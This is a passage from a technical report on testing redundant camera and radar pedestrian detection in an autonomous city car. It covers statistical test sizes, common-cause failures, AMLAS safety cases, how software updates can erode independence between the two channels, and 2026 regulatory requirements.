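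It is better to start from the detector's real misses. Testers run the detector on recorded drives in which they know where everyone was. For each miss, they note how long it lasted, how far away the person was, and the light, weather and surroundings. From these records they build a statistical model that determines whether the detector misses a given simulated person, and for how long. They insert the model between the simulated street and the planner, so they don't have to simulate realistic camera images.

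Even careful fault injection can mislead, usually by making the safeguards look better than they are. Using the radar's average miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in all weather builds in the assumption that the channels fail independently, so the results will appear to confirm it. The deleted person may also remain elsewhere in the software, such as in a free-space map that another program computes from the same camera, whereas a real miss might remove the person from both. If a tester covers the pedestrian with a black rectangle, a novelty detector may raise an alarm that it would never raise for a confident miss on an ordinary-looking image. The statistical model also contains only the kinds of miss that somebody has already recorded.

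### Testing each channel alone

A test of the whole car can fail to reveal that one channel isn't working. Suppose the radar is unplugged and the car drives towards 1,000 test pedestrians. If the camera detector misses only one pedestrian in 10,000, the car still has about a 90% chance of passing every test. Testers therefore need to record each channel's decision before the car combines them, and to run some tests of each channel with the other switched off.

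If a channel misses a fraction p of pedestrians, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit of p with 95% confidence, testers choose n so that a channel exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The table uses the city car's rate of one encounter every 10 hours and a test fleet of 20 cars that each drive 5,000 hours a year.

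| Claim | Encounters needed without a miss | Driving hours | Time for 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel misses at most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3.6 months |
| One channel misses at most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| Both channels miss the same person at most once in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 300 years |

The test encounters have to resemble those the car will meet and be separate from one another. Three thousand images of one dummy crossing one road count as one encounter, or only a few more.

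Even a good channel that misses only 1 person in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing this test by missing somebody in 3,000 encounters. A test plan can allow one miss, but showing the same limit of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,750 encounters. The testers must decide before the test whether to allow a miss, because extending a test only after a miss gives a bad channel a second chance to pass.

### Testing whether the channels fail together

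Suppose two channels each detect every person in the same 3,000 encounters. This supports an upper limit of one miss in 1,000 encounters for each channel. If their misses are independent, multiplying the limits gives at most one joint miss in a million encounters, after 30,000 hours of driving instead of 30 million. But the test directly supports a limit of only one joint miss in 1,000 encounters. The further factor of 1,000 comes entirely from assuming independence.

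To test that assumption, engineers have to check how often the second channel also misses people the first has missed. Showing that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 of them takes 3,000 of the first channel's misses. If the first channel misses one person in 1,000, collecting that many in ordinary traffic takes 3 million encounters. This method therefore reduces the amount of testing only if engineers can find or stage the first channel's misses much faster than they occur in traffic.

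For the city car, the developers need about 30,000 clean encounters for the detector and the redundancy guideline's 300 trials with people whom the detector misses. These take 300,000 hours of driving and a few weeks on a test track. But 95% confidence in each limit gives only about 90% confidence that both hold. To be 95% confident in both, the developers need about 37,000 encounters and 370 trials.

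The choice of trials can cause a larger problem. Suppose a parked van hides most of the person in one in five of the detector's real misses, and the radar also misses everybody in this position. If all the trials take place on an open track, the radar can pass every one. On the road, both channels would miss about 20 people in a million, when the limit is one.

No single kind of testing supplies all this evidence. Simulation is fast enough that 100 computers running in real time could get through 3 million ten-second encounters in three and a half days. But the results are only as accurate as the simulated radar, and the way radio waves bounce between a wet coat, a van and a metal railing is hard to simulate. Testers should repeat a sample of the simulated encounters on a track, including some in which the simulated radar only just detected the person.

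Recorded drives are better at showing shared causes of failure, because the same rain fell on both sensors. Engineers can replay the recordings through each new version of the software. However, they need to know who was actually there, and labellers who see only the camera images will miss the same figures in the dark that the detector missed. A third sensor on the test cars, such as a thermal camera, gives the labellers a separate source. Replay also can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, since the recorded traffic doesn't react.

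Monitoring after release reveals cases that nobody thought of. An article from the University of York argues that developers cannot make a perfect assurance argument at design time, so they must keep watching for unknown weaknesses and wrong assumptions about the environment. In the city car's fleet, the radar should catch about two of the detector's misses a week, and the detector should catch about 19 of the radar's. A rise in either number is an early warning. But when both channels miss somebody, the log shows nothing unusual, so the developer learns of the case only from another source, such as a collision, a passenger's complaint or a later review of the recordings.

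### Putting the evidence into one argument

A safety case connects these results to the claim that the car is safe. Engineers often draw it in *Goal Structuring Notation*, a diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The diagram also shows the assumptions and context each claim depends on.

The best-developed method for the learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers define the component's role and safety requirements, translate these into requirements on the model, justify the data, justify how they trained the model, verify the model, and check that it still meets its requirements once it is in the vehicle. Each stage has an *argument pattern*, a template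 of claims that developers fill in with their project's details. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

The data stage shows how specific the evidence has to be. The worked example is a road-sign detector for British roads. The developers have images from Germany, so they must remove signs that British roads don't have. Their camera differs from the one in the vehicle, so they argue that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. They have too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. An assessor can question each of these decisions. For instance, synthetic rain may not blur a sign the way real rain does.

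AMLAS also requires developers to keep three separate data sets. They train the model on the first, compare candidate models on the second, and don't see the third, the verification data, until they think a model is ready. This separation guards against a model passing by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 models on the same 30,000 encounters, and each model's true miss rate is one pedestrian in 10,000. Each model has a 5% chance of missing no one in the test. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one model missed no one.

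Paterson and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to think like adversaries and include more hard cases than ordinary driving would produce, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it means an assessor can't read the detector's miss rate on the road directly from the verification results. To estimate that rate, the developers need a representative set of encounters or must weight each kind of case by how often it occurs.

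An AMLAS safety case covers only part of the city car's argument. It assumes that engineers have already given the component the right safety requirements, and it doesn't test whether another channel catches the component's misses. *The missing link* (2021) offers a template for connecting a vehicle's safety requirements to the performance of its perception. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides one for an architecture with a safety monitor and at least one learned element. For the city car, the whole argument might rest on five claims.

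| Claim | Main evidence | A discovery that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 | An AMLAS safety case and 30,000 clean encounters | The encounters include no winter nights |
| The radar channel misses at most one in 100 of those people | 300 clean trials | Every dummy in the trials was moving |
| A fault in the detector's computer cannot delay or disable the radar channel | Fault injection | Testers injected faults only while the car was parked |
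| No shared cause is likely to defeat both channels | Dependent failure analysis | Both channels read the same calibration file |
| Updates keep the other claims true | Records of repeated tests | The developer retrained the detector without repeating the 300 trials |

The right-hand column is the most useful to an assessor. People who write a safety case want to finish it and naturally collect evidence in its favour. Asking them to list what would prove each claim wrong makes it harder for them to overlook evidence against it.

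### How an update can remove the diversity

Labelling images by hand is slow, so the detector's developers might use the radar to label new ones automatically. Wherever the radar detects a person, the software labels that part of the image "pedestrian", and it labels the rest as background. After training on these images, the new detector misses 50 pedestrians in a million instead of 100 and does better on every ordinary test.

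But the radar also failed to label the people it couldn't detect, so the new detector has learned to ignore some of them. Suppose the radar misses 10 of the 50 people the new detector misses. Both channels then miss 10 people in a million instead of one, so the car is ten times as dangerous, even though the detector misses half as many people and the hardware hasn't changed. Even the fleet's logs look better, because the radar now catches 40 of the detector's misses a year instead of 99. Repeating the 300 trials with people whom the *new* detector misses would reveal the problem, because the radar would fail in about 60 of them.

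A supplier's decision can have the same effect. Two perception teams may both adopt the same pretrained network because it is the best available, or engineers may move the radar software onto the detector's computer when they adopt a new chip. Each team sees only a sensible improvement to its own part. Someone therefore has to be responsible for keeping the channels different and have the power to stop a release.

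| Change | What it can weaken | What to recheck before release |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | Its misses may now overlap with the radar's | Repeat the 300 trials with the new detector's misses, and replay recordings of people whom the radar missed |
| New training data, labels or pretrained network | One channel may inherit the other's blind spots | Trace where the labels and the network came from |
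| New radar software or detection threshold | Fewer false alarms may mean more misses | Test the radar channel alone, counting both |
| New computer, operating system or power supply | The channels may compete for memory or lose power together | Repeat the dependent failure analysis and the fault injection |
| New map, calibration method or other shared data | Both channels may make the same error | Trace every input to the radar channel again |
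| New streets, speeds or weather | The car may meet more pedestrians or harder ones | Recalculate the failure budget, and check that the test encounters still resemble the road |

Repeating every test after every update would be safest, but it could delay an urgent correction by months. A reasonable compromise is to run the replays and simulations automatically on every version and keep the track trials for changes that affect either channel's perception. The developer can then release the update to a few supervised cars first, which limits the harm from an obvious mistake, but a few cars would take far too long to reveal a joint miss rate of 10 in a million.

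### What regulators require in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Countries can write one of the two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own rules. Canada should update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

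The other text is a draft UN Regulation, No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass or fail criteria. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them explained this in March, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence doesn't convince them.

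The clearest wording on redundancy comes from amendments proposed two weeks before the vote and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers would describe how an automated feature responds to failures, including by fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems or removal of the automated function. Redundancy is therefore one possible response among several, and the amendments set no number of channels. A developer could in principle propose a single channel, but the safety case would be much harder to defend. Manufacturers would also document the scope and limits of every simulation tool.

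The European Union already has binding rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated version, which includes later amendments, dates from 24 March 2026. The regulation covers automated parking and driverless vehicles that work on fixed routes or in a predefined area, as the city car does. Manufacturers must describe the vehicle's fallback strategy and how its design keeps it safe during faults, in disturbances such as fog, and outside its operational design domain. They must also report on its safety in service.

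The 2022 text treats a missed detection as a safety matter even when no component has failed. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because this definition covers only overall risk, an assessor should still ask for separate figures for pedestrians.

In January 2026, China's delegate told the UN working party that the country's national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions.

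The United States helped write the global text but hasn't turned it into a binding national rule. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft in January. On 31 July it began taking comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and it will accept them until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. American developers can also follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but leaves the developer to justify what level of safety is sufficient.

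The UN rules are already due for revision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would be relevant to events like the San Francisco power cut.
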